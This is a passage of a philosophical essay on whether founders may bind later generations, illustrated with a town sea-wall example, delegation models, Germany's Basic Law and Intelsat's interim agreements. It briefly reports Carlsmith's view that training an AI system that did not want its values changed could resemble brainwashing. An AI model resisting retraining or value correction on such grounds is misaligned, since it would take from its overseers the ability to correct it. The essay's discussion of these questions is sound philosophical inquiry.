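Each generation also resists the power of those before it, by changing its surroundings and rebelling against tradition. But if one generation learned to give its descendants whatever character it pleased, that resistance would end. Lewis expects that a few hundred people, whom he calls the "conditioners", would then rule billions. The last human beings would have wonderful machines but less power than anyone before them, because the conditioners would already have decided how people would use those machines.

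Lewis knows that teachers have always tried to mould children. He thinks earlier teachers differed from the conditioners because they accepted the morality they taught and claimed no right to change it. He calls this morality the Tao, and believes it is objective and that traditional cultures broadly share it. He compares these teachers to old birds teaching young ones to fly, and the conditioners, who regard conscience as something to manufacture, to poultry-keepers. Lewis argues that because the conditioners have put every moral standard in question, they have only their own impulses to guide them. He thinks their subjects might be happy but would be artefacts and no longer human.

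Carlsmith takes the worry seriously but thinks Lewis calls too many things tyranny. If there is no objective morality, a Roman father who teaches his son that it is sweet to die for one's country is also imposing a preference, and so is a mother who teaches her daughter to share. Small children have no settled outlook, and someone has to help form one, so parents can't avoid this by teaching only what their children would endorse. On Lewis's argument, every parent would then be a small tyrant. Carlsmith adds that even if this were true, it would not be evidence that objective morality exists.

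He also objects to the assumption that whatever freedom the conditioners gain, their successors must lose. In his example, you can create either Alice, who loves paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy, and whoever you create will get a machine that can make either. You choose Bob because you know he will make joy. Carlsmith argues that Bob is as free as anyone else. He can think for as long as he likes, and nobody threatens him or punishes him for considering paperclips. If Bob were unfree because something caused his values, nobody would be free, since genes and upbringing cause everyone's values.

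This seems right about Bob's freedom to act on his values, but it doesn't answer the complaint about equality, since you chose Bob's values and he had no say in yours. A dictator could fill the future with happy copies of himself, and each copy would be free in Carlsmith's sense. Carlsmith mentions this case and counts it as possible tyranny.

### One child and a whole generation

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a claim against this sort of control. He thought a child has some rights she can't use yet, which adults must keep for her until she can. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) gives his example of the right to walk, which someone can violate "by cutting off the child's legs" while she is too young to walk. Feinberg wanted children to reach adulthood with as many opportunities as possible.

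It is hard to say what a child's right to an open future requires, because pursuing some opportunities rules out others. Four hours of tennis a day may make a professional tennis career possible but prevent most other careers. Joseph Millum argues in *Foundation of Child's Right to Open Future* that Feinberg's account can't settle what children are owed. *Feinberg, Mills, and the Child's Right to an Open Future* reports similar disagreement about genetic selection.

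The philosopher Jürgen Habermas accepts genetic intervention to prevent serious disease but objects to designing a child to be better. He fears that a designed person could not see herself as the author of her own life, or as the equal of the people who designed her. Teenagers can argue with their parents about their upbringing in a way that they cannot argue with their genes. According to Metapsychology's review of *The Future of Human Nature*, Habermas accepts that if genetic intervention is wrong because it closes off a child's future, then so is a childhood of nothing but tennis. In *Genetic intervention and the parent-child relationship*, McConnell (2010) discusses Habermas and Lewis together and argues that such objections fail, though he tries to explain why so many people find them attractive.

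In some ways, a later generation's claim to an open future is stronger than a child's. Parents may decide for a child because she can't yet decide for herself, but most successors will be competent adults when the founders' law binds them, so the founders can't claim a parent's authority over them. Parents' authority also ends when the child grows up, while a permanent law has no end date.

A generation also differs from a child in that some of its members choose for the others, whereas a child who chooses a career closes off only her own alternatives. Keeping every option open for the town therefore includes leaving a majority free to abandon the families by the harbour. Feinberg's right belongs to individuals, so it may support a law that protects those families from the majority.

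The next generation will have successors too. Suppose the present must not build on the empty strip behind the wall, so that the next generation can choose what to do with it. If the next generation owes its successors the same, it can't build there either, and neither can any later generation. So the duty can't be to pass on every option. At most, each generation must leave enough good options and have a good reason for closing any option permanently.

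### Where influence becomes domination

Every upbringing shapes values, so the objection can't be merely that somebody shaped them. A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggests that Bob is freer if he can find out that someone chose his values and can then reject them. The same reader contrasts making a work of art with locking someone in a room to hear propaganda all day. Both may change a person's values, but people can ignore the art or make their own in reply.

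The founders could use either method in the town. They could teach children to fear the sea, to read tide gauges and to argue with their teachers. Or they could give every child a drug that makes it impossible to doubt the law on the wall's height. Both methods produce residents who support the law. But if the sea rises faster than expected, only the taught residents can change their minds. Even if it doesn't, the drugged residents support the law only because the founders took away their ability to doubt it.

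Carlsmith looks at similar features, including whether people consent, understand what may happen to them, and can leave. How the influence works also matters, since a thought experiment gives someone a reason to consider, while directly altering her brain bypasses her judgement. He thinks these features matter even if moral truths exist, because believing in the true religion wouldn't justify an inquisition. He also applies them to artificial minds. Developers train these by repeatedly altering existing systems, so if such a system developed interests and didn't want its values changed, the training could resemble brainwashing.

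Part of Lewis's test also holds without his belief in an objective morality. He compares traditional teachers to grown birds, who themselves fly, teaching young birds to fly. Founders who live under the rule they pass on, and let their pupils question it, treat the pupils more like equals than founders who exempt themselves do.

If the founders declined to influence their successors at all, chance, natural selection and other people would still shape the successors' values, as Carlsmith points out. Someone who worries about domination therefore has to compare the founders' teaching with the influences that would replace it.

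### Rules that give people powers

Some constraints also make choices possible. The political theorist Stephen Holmes argues that constitutions do this, and compares their rules to those of grammar, which restrict how people combine words but let them communicate. The residents can't jointly decide how high to build the wall until they have a rule about who votes and how many votes are enough. They can't vote on that rule without already having a voting rule. If they inherit one, they can use it to decide the wall's height.

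A generation that inherited no rules would have fewer restrictions but could do less. This is a reply to Paine's demand that every generation be as free as the ones before it. It also explains why Madison feared a gap between constitutions, when people would have lost the means of agreeing on a new one.

But successors' need for some rule doesn't entitle the founders to impose any rule they like. A law that fixes the wall at four metres gives nobody a power they would otherwise lack. A voting rule that left out the harbour families would help the people on the hill to act together, but it would subject the harbour families to decisions they had no vote in. The argument also does little to justify making a rule hard to change. If repeal takes two-thirds of the votes and 60% of residents want it, the threshold the founders set lets the other 40% keep the law.

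### Complaints from people who would not otherwise exist

A law passed by a town's founders changes where people live and work, and so who meets whom and when they have children. After several generations, perhaps nobody in the town would have existed if the founders had passed a different law. Suppose Anna, born 150 years later, complains that the law makes her life worse. Without it she would never have been born, so if her life is worth living, it is hard to say how the founders harmed her. This is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous.

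The difficulty arises because Anna's existence depends on what the founders did, not because time has passed. *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?* explains that Feinberg thought people could harm a child before her birth by damaging interests she would have later. If a careless driver injures a pregnant woman and her child is born unable to walk, the child has a complaint, because she would have existed and been able to walk if he had driven carefully. Anna can't make the same complaint about the founders. Children already at school when the founders pass their law will live under it for decades, but the problem doesn't arise for them.

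Anna can also complain about what is happening now. Officials enforce the old law against her today, and they could stop without changing the fact that she was born. Paine's argument works well here because living people are doing the binding. It works less well for the constitution MacAskill imagines, which an artificial system enforces forever, because there may be no official who could stop the enforcement.

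Another reply is that an act can violate someone's rights without making them worse off. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who have a child only because a buyer has paid them to produce a slave. The child would not exist without the sale and may be glad to be alive, but the couple have clearly wronged him. If Anna has a right to take part in governing her town, founders who made sure she never could may have wronged her in the same way. Carlsmith likewise thinks that people who create others may owe them resources and rights even if those others are happy to exist.

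One could instead say that a future in which people govern themselves is better, without identifying a victim. That avoids the problem, but it turns the objection into a claim about how good the outcome is. Enough dry winters could then outweigh it, and the resident who complained about her wall was trying to rule that out.

### How strong a presumption

These arguments support a presumption that people who live under a rule should be able to change it, and whoever wants to prevent them needs a good reason. The presumption grows stronger the longer the rule lasts and the harder it is to escape, and it is strongest against rules that would work by removing successors' ability to question them. But the arguments don't support a ban on binding successors. Paine's principle can't be absolute, because a generation with unlimited freedom could use it to bind the next one, as when a council free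 to sell the harbour to a tyrant does so and later residents may not be free to do anything.

The need to protect other people can defeat it. Carlsmith imagines a Nazi about to kill five children, whom you can stop only with a dart that permanently makes him kind. He thinks you may fire it at the Nazi, but not at a peaceful neighbour who likes stacking paperclips. By the same reasoning, the founders may stop the hill from drowning the harbour, or one council from making itself permanent, but they may not forbid a style of architecture because they find it ugly. The founders can also justify a rule by showing that successors need it to decide anything together. Or they can show, as Madison does, that it requires successors to pay only a fair share for something they use.

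Confidence that one's values are correct does not by itself justify binding successors, since every founder has it. People who judge futures only by their total value will disagree, because they think binding is wrong only if it makes the future worse. They may still accept a presumption against binding as a rule of thumb, given how often past generations have been confidently wrong.

*Longtermism and the Ethics of Intergenerational Meddling*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the hypothetical case of descendants who think the best life is one spent in a digital pod with an artificial companion. Many people today would find this horrible and might want to prevent it. The presumption protects the descendants if they choose their pods knowing the alternatives and can leave. But if they seal their children in from birth and never tell them there is an outside world, people today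 would have a reason to stop them that doesn't depend on distaste for pods.

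## How much to constrain successors, and by what kind of rule

Founders who may bind their successors still have to decide how tightly. The council that rebuilds the sea wall will know far more about the sea than the founders do, but it may care less about floods. Economists call this a delegation problem, in which a principal leaves a decision to an agent who has better information but different aims. In the standard version, the principal can't pay the agent to behave and can only choose which decisions to allow. Much of the research builds on Bengt Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation*.

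### A minimum height for the wall

Suppose the town will need a wall between 4 and 6 metres high, with every height in that range equally likely. The founders don't know the right height. The council will know it but will build b metres lower, because it would rather spend the money on something else. The founders' loss is the square of the gap between the height needed and the height built, so missing by a metre is four times as bad as missing by half a metre. This is Holmström's model as Anesi and Seidmann (2009) describe it in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, except that their agent aims too high rather than too low.

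If the founders fix the wall at 5 metres, the gap is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 metre, so the average loss, which is the gap squared, is 1/3. If they leave the council free, the gap is always b and the loss is b².

They could also set a minimum height, m. The council then builds m whenever it would have preferred something lower, which happens if the height needed, s, is below m + b. Otherwise it builds b metres too low, as before. The expected loss is:

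L(m) = ½ × [ ∫ (s − m)² ds + (6 − m − b) × b² ]

where the integral runs from s = 4 to s = m + b and equals [(m − 4)³ + b³]/3. Raising m changes the loss at the rate ½ × [(m − 4)² − b²]. This is negative below m = 4 + b and positive above it, so the best minimum is 4 + b. At that point the minimum binds when the town needs between 4 and 4 + 2b metres, and it equals the average need in those cases. Substituting it into the formula gives a loss of b² − ⅔b³.

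| Council's bias (b) | Best minimum | Loss with the minimum | Loss with full discretion | Loss with a fixed 5-metre wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 4.2 m | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.333 |
| 0.7 m | 4.7 m | 0.261 | 0.490 | 0.333 |
| 1 m | 5 m | 0.333 | 1.000 | 0.333 |

A council with a small bias hardly needs a rule. At b = 0.2 the minimum binds one time in five and saves little. At b = 0.7 a fixed height is better than full discretion, but the minimum is better than either. At b = 1 the minimum is 5 metres, and the council would want to build higher only if the town needed more than 6, which never happens. It therefore always builds exactly 5 metres, as it would under a fixed rule.

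The founders' ignorance matters as much as the council's bias. If the town might need anything from 3 to 7 metres, a fixed 5-metre wall loses 1.333. With a bias of 1 metre, the best minimum is now 4 metres and loses only 0.667. In this model a fixed rule is best only if the bias is at least half the width of the range. The IPCC's likely figures for sea-level rise, from the lowest emissions to the highest, span about 0.7 metres for 2100 and 6.5 metres for 2300. If every height in those ranges were equally likely, a fixed wall would be best only if the bias were at least 0.37 metres for 2100 and 3.25 metres for 2300. Looking further ahead therefore favours discretion, unless successors' aims drift as fast as the founders' uncertainty grows.

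### Commitment and flexibility

The same trade-off arises within one person's life. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, consider someone who knows she'll be tempted to overspend but doesn't yet know how badly she'll need the money. Beforehand, she wants to maximise θU(c) + W(k), where c is what she spends, k is what she saves and θ is how urgent her spending needs turn out to be. When the time comes to spend, she multiplies W(k), the value of her savings, by a number β below 1.

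She therefore behaves like an untempted person whose needs are θ/β. Suppose needs range from 0.5 to 1.5 and β is 0.75. When her need is 1.2, she wants to spend like someone with a need of 1.6, which nobody ever has. No circumstances could justify that much spending, so a rule that forbids it can only help. A council that asks for a 3.9-metre wall is in the same position, because the town always needs a higher one. The best minimum is slightly higher still, so it also rules out some requests that could be justified but usually aren't.

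Amador, Werning and Angeletos conclude that the best rule always includes a minimum level of saving, which rises with the strength of the temptation to spend. This minimum is the only constraint required if the likelihood of a need doesn't fall too steeply as needs become more urgent. They apply the result to constitutions that cap public spending and to laws that require a minimum amount of schooling. Both cases involve two parties who disagree, and the reason for the disagreement doesn't matter. Halac and Yared point out that a fiscal constitution can't prescribe a policy for every contingency, so some discretion may be best.

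But a minimum isn't always the best rule. Suppose the town is equally likely to need 4 metres or 6, and the council's bias is 0.7. With a 4-metre minimum, the council builds 4 when the town needs 4 and 5.3 when it needs 6, for an average loss of 0.245. If the law instead allows only walls of 4 or 6 metres, the council builds 6 when the town needs 6, because 6 is closer than 4 to the 5.3 metres it wants. The average loss is zero. Anesi and Seidmann find that when only a limited number of situations can arise, forbidding compromises is often better. They compare this to telling a jury that it may not convict someone of manslaughter merely because it can't agree on murder.

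A rule can also attach a burden to an option instead of forbidding it. Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* corrects two of the earlier paper's results by showing that the best rule may include "money-burning", meaning that the rule deliberately makes some choices waste resources. The town might let the council go below the minimum only after a long and costly public inquiry. That might deter a council that only wanted to save money, while one with strong reasons would still hold the inquiry.

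### Successors who respond to the rule

In the model, the council knows the right height whatever the law says. But if the law fixes the wall at 5 metres, the council has little reason to read the tide gauges or employ engineers, and a later council that repealed the law might find that nobody in the town knew how high to build. Ball and Gao (2024) show that when agents have to make an effort to learn the facts, leaving a gap in the permitted range can help, because an agent who stays ignorant then does worse. A fixed rule removes the incentive to learn, and so can damage the steering capacity that would have made discretion safe.

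More knowledge doesn't always help the founders, though. Suppose the council has a bias of 0.4 and knows only whether the town needs a wall above or below 5 metres. The founders allow only two heights, 4.5 and 5.5 metres. The council picks the lower wall when the need is below 5 metres and the higher one when it is above, and the average loss is 0.083. A council that knew the exact height needed would lose 0.117 under the best minimum, because it would use its knowledge to build too low. Anesi and Seidmann prove a general result of this kind for agents with an intermediate bias. Founders who teach their successors more without making them care more may therefore get less of what they want, although in this example the founders must also choose exactly the right two heights.

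Founders are unlikely to know b either. *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* (Tanner 2018) studies principals who are unsure what their agents want. In the sea-wall model, if b is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.7, the best minimum is 4.51 metres, slightly above the 4.45 metres that would be best for the average bias. Large biases do disproportionate harm under squared loss, so uncertainty about motives makes the best rule a little stricter.

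As the economist Kleiner notes, the standard model also assumes that the agent chooses along a single dimension. Real councils choose many things at once. A council that wants to save money could meet the minimum height but skimp on the foundations. The founders might respond with a rule about foundations, then one about drainage, and end up specifying everything.

### If the founders are the biased ones

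The model measures every loss by the founders' standard, so the council's preference for a lower wall counts as bias. But the council might be right. Perhaps a high wall would cut off the salt marsh from the tides, and later residents have come to care about the animals that live there, as the founders should have done. In that case, the council's preference reflects moral progress, and the minimum height enforces the founders' mistake.

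Founders can allow for this by assigning a probability q that the council's preferred height is the right one. With squared loss, the best rule depends only on the weighted average of the two standards, which is qb metres below the founders' own. The council builds only (1 − q)b too low relative to that average, so the best minimum becomes 4 + (1 − 2q)b. If b is 0.7, founders who are certain of their own standard set the minimum at 4.7 metres. Those who think there is a one in four chance that the council is right set it at 4.35, and those who think the chance is even set it at 4.

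So doubt about one's own values loosens the rule, but a q of one half doesn't remove it. q is hard to choose. The abolition of slavery suggests that later people can correct terrible mistakes, but the evidence on successors' motives is too mixed to support a number. Founders who badly need to doubt themselves are also the least likely to choose a high q.

Founders can also be biased in the ordinary sense. They might want successors to pay for the wall because it protects their own houses. In Amador, Werning and Angeletos's fiscal example, society restrains a government that is too inclined to spend, but in practice members of a government often write the constitution. A generation could borrow heavily and then write a rule against borrowing that constrains only its successors.

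### Waiting before an irreversible decision

The wall's height matters less if the next council can change it cheaply. Building houses on the empty strip behind it would be much harder to undo. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that people who expect to learn more should be less willing to take irreversible steps than a comparison of average outcomes suggests.

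Suppose houses on the strip would be worth £10 million. There is a 30% chance that the sea will rise so fast that the town needs the land for a wider wall, which would then be worth £25 million. Otherwise the land is no use for defence. If the founders decide now, they build the houses, because the wider wall is worth only £7.5 million on average. If they wait until they know how fast the sea is rising, they can build whichever is better, which is worth £14.5 million on average (0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 10). Waiting is better unless the delay costs more than £4.5 million.

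The case for waiting assumes that whoever decides later will choose well and that nobody else builds on the land in the meantime. Either assumption could be wrong. Suppose the right policy is worth 100 and any other is worth nothing. The founders can fix policy A now, which has a 60% chance of being right, so fixing it is worth 60. If they wait, and successors choose rightly 80% of the time, waiting is worth 80. But if there is a 25% chance that someone else first imposes a worthless policy, waiting is worth only 0.75 × 80, or 60, and the founders have no reason to prefer either option.

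If a decision made now has a 60% chance of being right, waiting for successors who are certain to choose rightly is better only if the chance of pre-emption is below 40%. If successors are right 70% of the time, that chance must be below about 14%. A yearly risk of 1% adds up to 25% in about 29 years, so a delay that long is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right decision from 60% to more than 80%.

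The result also depends on how bad the alternative is. If the rivals' policy would be worth 40 instead of nothing, the value of waiting rises to 70. People who regard everyone else's plans as worthless will therefore act too soon, as will people who are too sure of their own. Someone who thinks policy A is 90% likely to be right will lock it in now even without any rivals, and dogmatists often feel at least that sure.

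Founders can sometimes reduce the risk of pre-emption directly. If they negotiate an agreement that halves this risk to 12.5%, waiting is worth 70. The agreement might itself become permanent and stop anyone from ever choosing the right policy, but it would still be worth having unless the chance of this were more than about 14%. That chance depends on the kind of rule they choose.

### Five kinds of rule

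A *minimum standard* works well when the founders can recognise a disaster but not the ideal. It also lets successors build higher if the town needs more protection than the founders expected. If the town turns out to need 7 metres, a rule fixing the wall at 5 metres gives a loss of 4. Under a 4.2-metre minimum, a council with a bias of 0.2 builds 6.8 metres, for a loss of 0.04. But the founders must know which way their successors will err, because a council that wastes money on walls that are too high needs a maximum instead.

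A *ban on irreversible acts* protects options without choosing among them. It suits the empty strip, which is worth keeping empty until people know how fast the sea is rising. A permanent ban would defeat its purpose, because nobody could ever build the wider wall. Inaction can also be irreversible. If the council may not touch the strip while the old wall is failing, flooding will remove the choice. The ban should therefore include a condition for ending it, such as a certain tide level or a vote after twenty years.

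*Amendment procedures* let successors change almost anything, but slowly. Sweden's parliament normally has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. Suppose a proposal that is only briefly popular has a 30% chance of passing any one vote, and a sound reform has an 80% chance. If the two votes are independent, the briefly popular proposal passes both 9% of the time and the sound reform 64%. The second vote is a much weaker safeguard if the winners of the first can control the election.

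A rule with an *expiry date* lapses, rather than staying in force, if successors do nothing. Jefferson wanted every law to lapse after nineteen years, but Madison feared that good laws would lapse along with bad ones. Suppose each review renews a good rule 90% of the time and a bad rule 30% of the time. After five reviews, 59% of the good rules survive and only about 0.2% of the bad ones. An expiry date therefore suits a rule that the founders aren't sure about, but a 41% chance of losing a good rule is far too high when that rule protects free elections.

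An *unamendable clause* protects something from change by any ordinary procedure. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 allows most amendments if two-thirds of both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat agree, but it forbids any amendment that would affect certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the country's federal structure. The drafters remembered 1933, when the Reichstag gave Hitler the power to make laws, in a vote that formally met the requirements for amending the constitution. An unamendable clause alone might not have stopped him, since his supporters had already arrested or intimidated many of his opponents, but it would have denied him the appearance of legality.

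People can entrench bad things in the same way. The United States Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. That clause did limited damage as a constitutional obstacle because it had an expiry date. In 1861 Congress approved an amendment with no expiry date that would have barred any later amendment letting Congress abolish slavery in the states, but too few states ratified it.

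The best rule depends largely on how much the founders know. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, distinguish targeted reforms, which pursue a particular outcome or avert a particular threat, from broad ones, which improve conditions generally. They think targeted reforms are more plausible when people are more confident about what will help in the long run. One broad approach they describe is making institutions "better at getting better", for example by helping them experiment and learn. In the town, this might mean a law requiring the council to publish the tide records and test two wall designs before choosing one. The council would keep its discretion but be more likely to use it well.

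### How Intelsat's interim agreements worked

Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites, is one of the few organisations that planned to be temporary and followed the plan. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements to set it up. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States wanted a quick success in the space race and had a large technical lead. The Europeans were in a weak position but expected it to improve, so they accepted terms that favoured the United States in return for a promise to renegotiate.

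The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and a limit on the share that new members could take ensured that it would never have less than 50.5%. But important decisions also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members hadn't agreed within sixty days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but couldn't block it for ever.

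The treaty, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), required the governing committee to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The United States then had to call a conference within three months, and the members were to aim for a new agreement by 1 January 1970. The treaty left open whether members would keep the interim system or create a permanent organisation with its own staff. But whatever they chose had to follow the original aims, be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect existing investments and give all parties a chance to influence policy.

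The committee reported on time, in December 1968, but the members needed three conferences and didn't agree on a text until May 1971. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* took effect in February 1973, three years late. It capped the American share of the vote at 40% and, after a transition that lasted until 1979, took management of the system away from COMSAT, the American company that had been running it. The agreement describes the organisation's purpose as carrying the interim work forward "on a definitive basis".

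The interim treaty had no expiry date and stayed in force until its replacement took effect, so the satellites always had an owner during the talks. This avoided the gap that Madison feared, but it also gave whoever benefited from the old terms a reason to stall, and American negotiators had hoped to prolong those terms for as long as possible. A fixed expiry date would have given the advantage to members who disliked the system, since they could have threatened to let it collapse. The duty to report and hold a conference by certain dates was a compromise. It didn't guarantee an agreement, but it prevented the majority shareholder from putting off the discussion indefinitely.

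The United States also used its early influence during the interim period to get geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, chosen over the lower, moving satellites that the telephone company AT&T had been developing. Giving up votes later mattered less to the United States after that choice. People who set up a temporary body therefore need to consider which of its decisions will outlast it.

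Intelsat's members also accepted the new terms when the American lead was shrinking. An interim arrangement is much less reliable if one party expects to grow stronger. This matters for the proposals that Intelsat has inspired. The note *Thoughts on AGI and world government* suggests that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) might turn into a world government, and recommends that it begin under "an explicitly interim and time-bound arrangement". Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes avoiding locking in major decisions where possible, but giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI. If such a project became as powerful as a world government, its members could break their promise to renegotiate on a set date. The promise would be credible only if outsiders kept control of something the project needed, as other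 countries did with the sites for Intelsat's ground stations.

### Reauthorisation and the allocation of space

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people reauthorise them after a set period, such as twenty years, because AGI might otherwise enforce a commitment indefinitely. The period could instead end once computers had done a certain amount of computation. This might make sense if artificial minds came to think and change things much faster than people do, since twenty years could then bring as much change as several centuries do now.

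He thinks temporary rules are most attractive where nobody is yet wise enough to decide. His example is the rights of artificial minds, since either owning such minds or giving them the vote could be a terrible mistake. A twenty-year rule would at least make people reconsider the question. But those who gained from the first rule would have had twenty years to become richer and more influential, so they might win the review whatever the merits of their case. MacAskill makes a similar point about voting systems, which are hard to reform because any change shifts power away from someone.

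MacAskill also proposes delaying the allocation of resources in space. The Sun gives out about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so whoever claimed a large share of it first could outgrow everyone else without fighting them. Nearly all the other resources anyone could ever use lie beyond the solar system. He thinks the likely default is first come, first served, or "seizers keepers". He would prefer restrictions on early claims, which could be outright bans, a requirement for international approval or informal norms.

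Some of these rules could take effect only on a condition, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. People would give up almost nothing by adopting such a rule today, when hardly anyone has an interest to defend, and it would begin to bind when the stakes become large. MacAskill also suggests that new space laws forbid travel beyond the solar system without international agreement, unless inspectors could verify that the purpose was scientific. He thinks this provision would meet little opposition for now.

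These restrictions are meant to lower the chance that someone else decides first, which was 25% in the earlier example. They do this only if they bind the countries and companies most able to break them. If careful countries wait and a reckless one doesn't, the delay gives the reckless one a larger share. MacAskill says that his proposals are brief and untested and that many may turn out to be misguided or even harmful.

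A delay also needs a way to end. Requiring every country to approve the allocation of space would create the kind of veto that Hanson feared in the long reflection. If a majority can approve it, its members may divide the galaxy among themselves. The people who write the procedure for lifting the ban will therefore be making much of the decision they meant to postpone.

### Rules that keep choices open by staying closed

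Suppose the town wants every future council to be free to govern as it sees fit. If a council can cancel elections by a simple majority, one council can take that freedom from all the later ones. If each four-year council has a one in 50 chance of doing so, the chance that elections last for two centuries is about 36%. If a harder procedure lowered the risk to one in 500, that chance would rise to about 90%. Each council would lose only the power to cancel elections by a simple majority.

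This is the best case for a rule that can't be changed. The rule prevents any one generation from choosing for all the later ones, without dictating what any of them should choose. A law that fixes the wall at 5 metres can't be defended this way, because repealing it takes no options away from later councils, which could pass it again.

But a rule that protects choice, such as a clause guaranteeing elections, still has to say who may choose. If the founders had permanently limited the vote to residents over 21, nobody could have lowered the age to 18. If they had promised a vote to every "person", a court might one day have to decide whether the word covered artificial minds, and the ruling could determine who governs the town. The founders would have settled one of the largest questions of the future without thinking about it. Leaving the word vague gives successors some discretion, but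 most of that discretion goes to judges.

Germany's clause also doesn't list itself among the things that nobody may amend, so in principle a parliament could repeal it and then amend the principles it protects. German lawyers generally reply that the clause must protect itself, or it would be pointless. That reading seems sensible, but it depends on judges accepting it and the government obeying them.

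A rule can instead be nearly closed. The founders might let successors abolish elections only if ten councils in a row vote for it, which would take about forty years. A reform that each council was 95% likely to support would pass about 60% of the time, while one that each was 30% likely to support would almost never pass. These figures assume that the votes are independent, but a council that wanted to stay in power would use the forty years to make sure its friends won the next nine elections. So a slow procedure works well against passing enthusiasms, but stopping a would-be dictator may require people outside the council who can refuse to go along, such as courts, neighbouring towns or the residents themselves.

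Making a rule impossible to change is also dangerous, because people who can't change a bad rule lawfully may overthrow the whole system to get rid of it. The Basic Law provides a way out in its last article, under which it ceases to apply when a constitution freely adopted by the German people comes into force. Lawyers disagree about whether the new constitution would have to keep the protected principles. If it would not, the principles could be changed, but only by an open decision of the whole people, not by a parliament that happened to have the votes.
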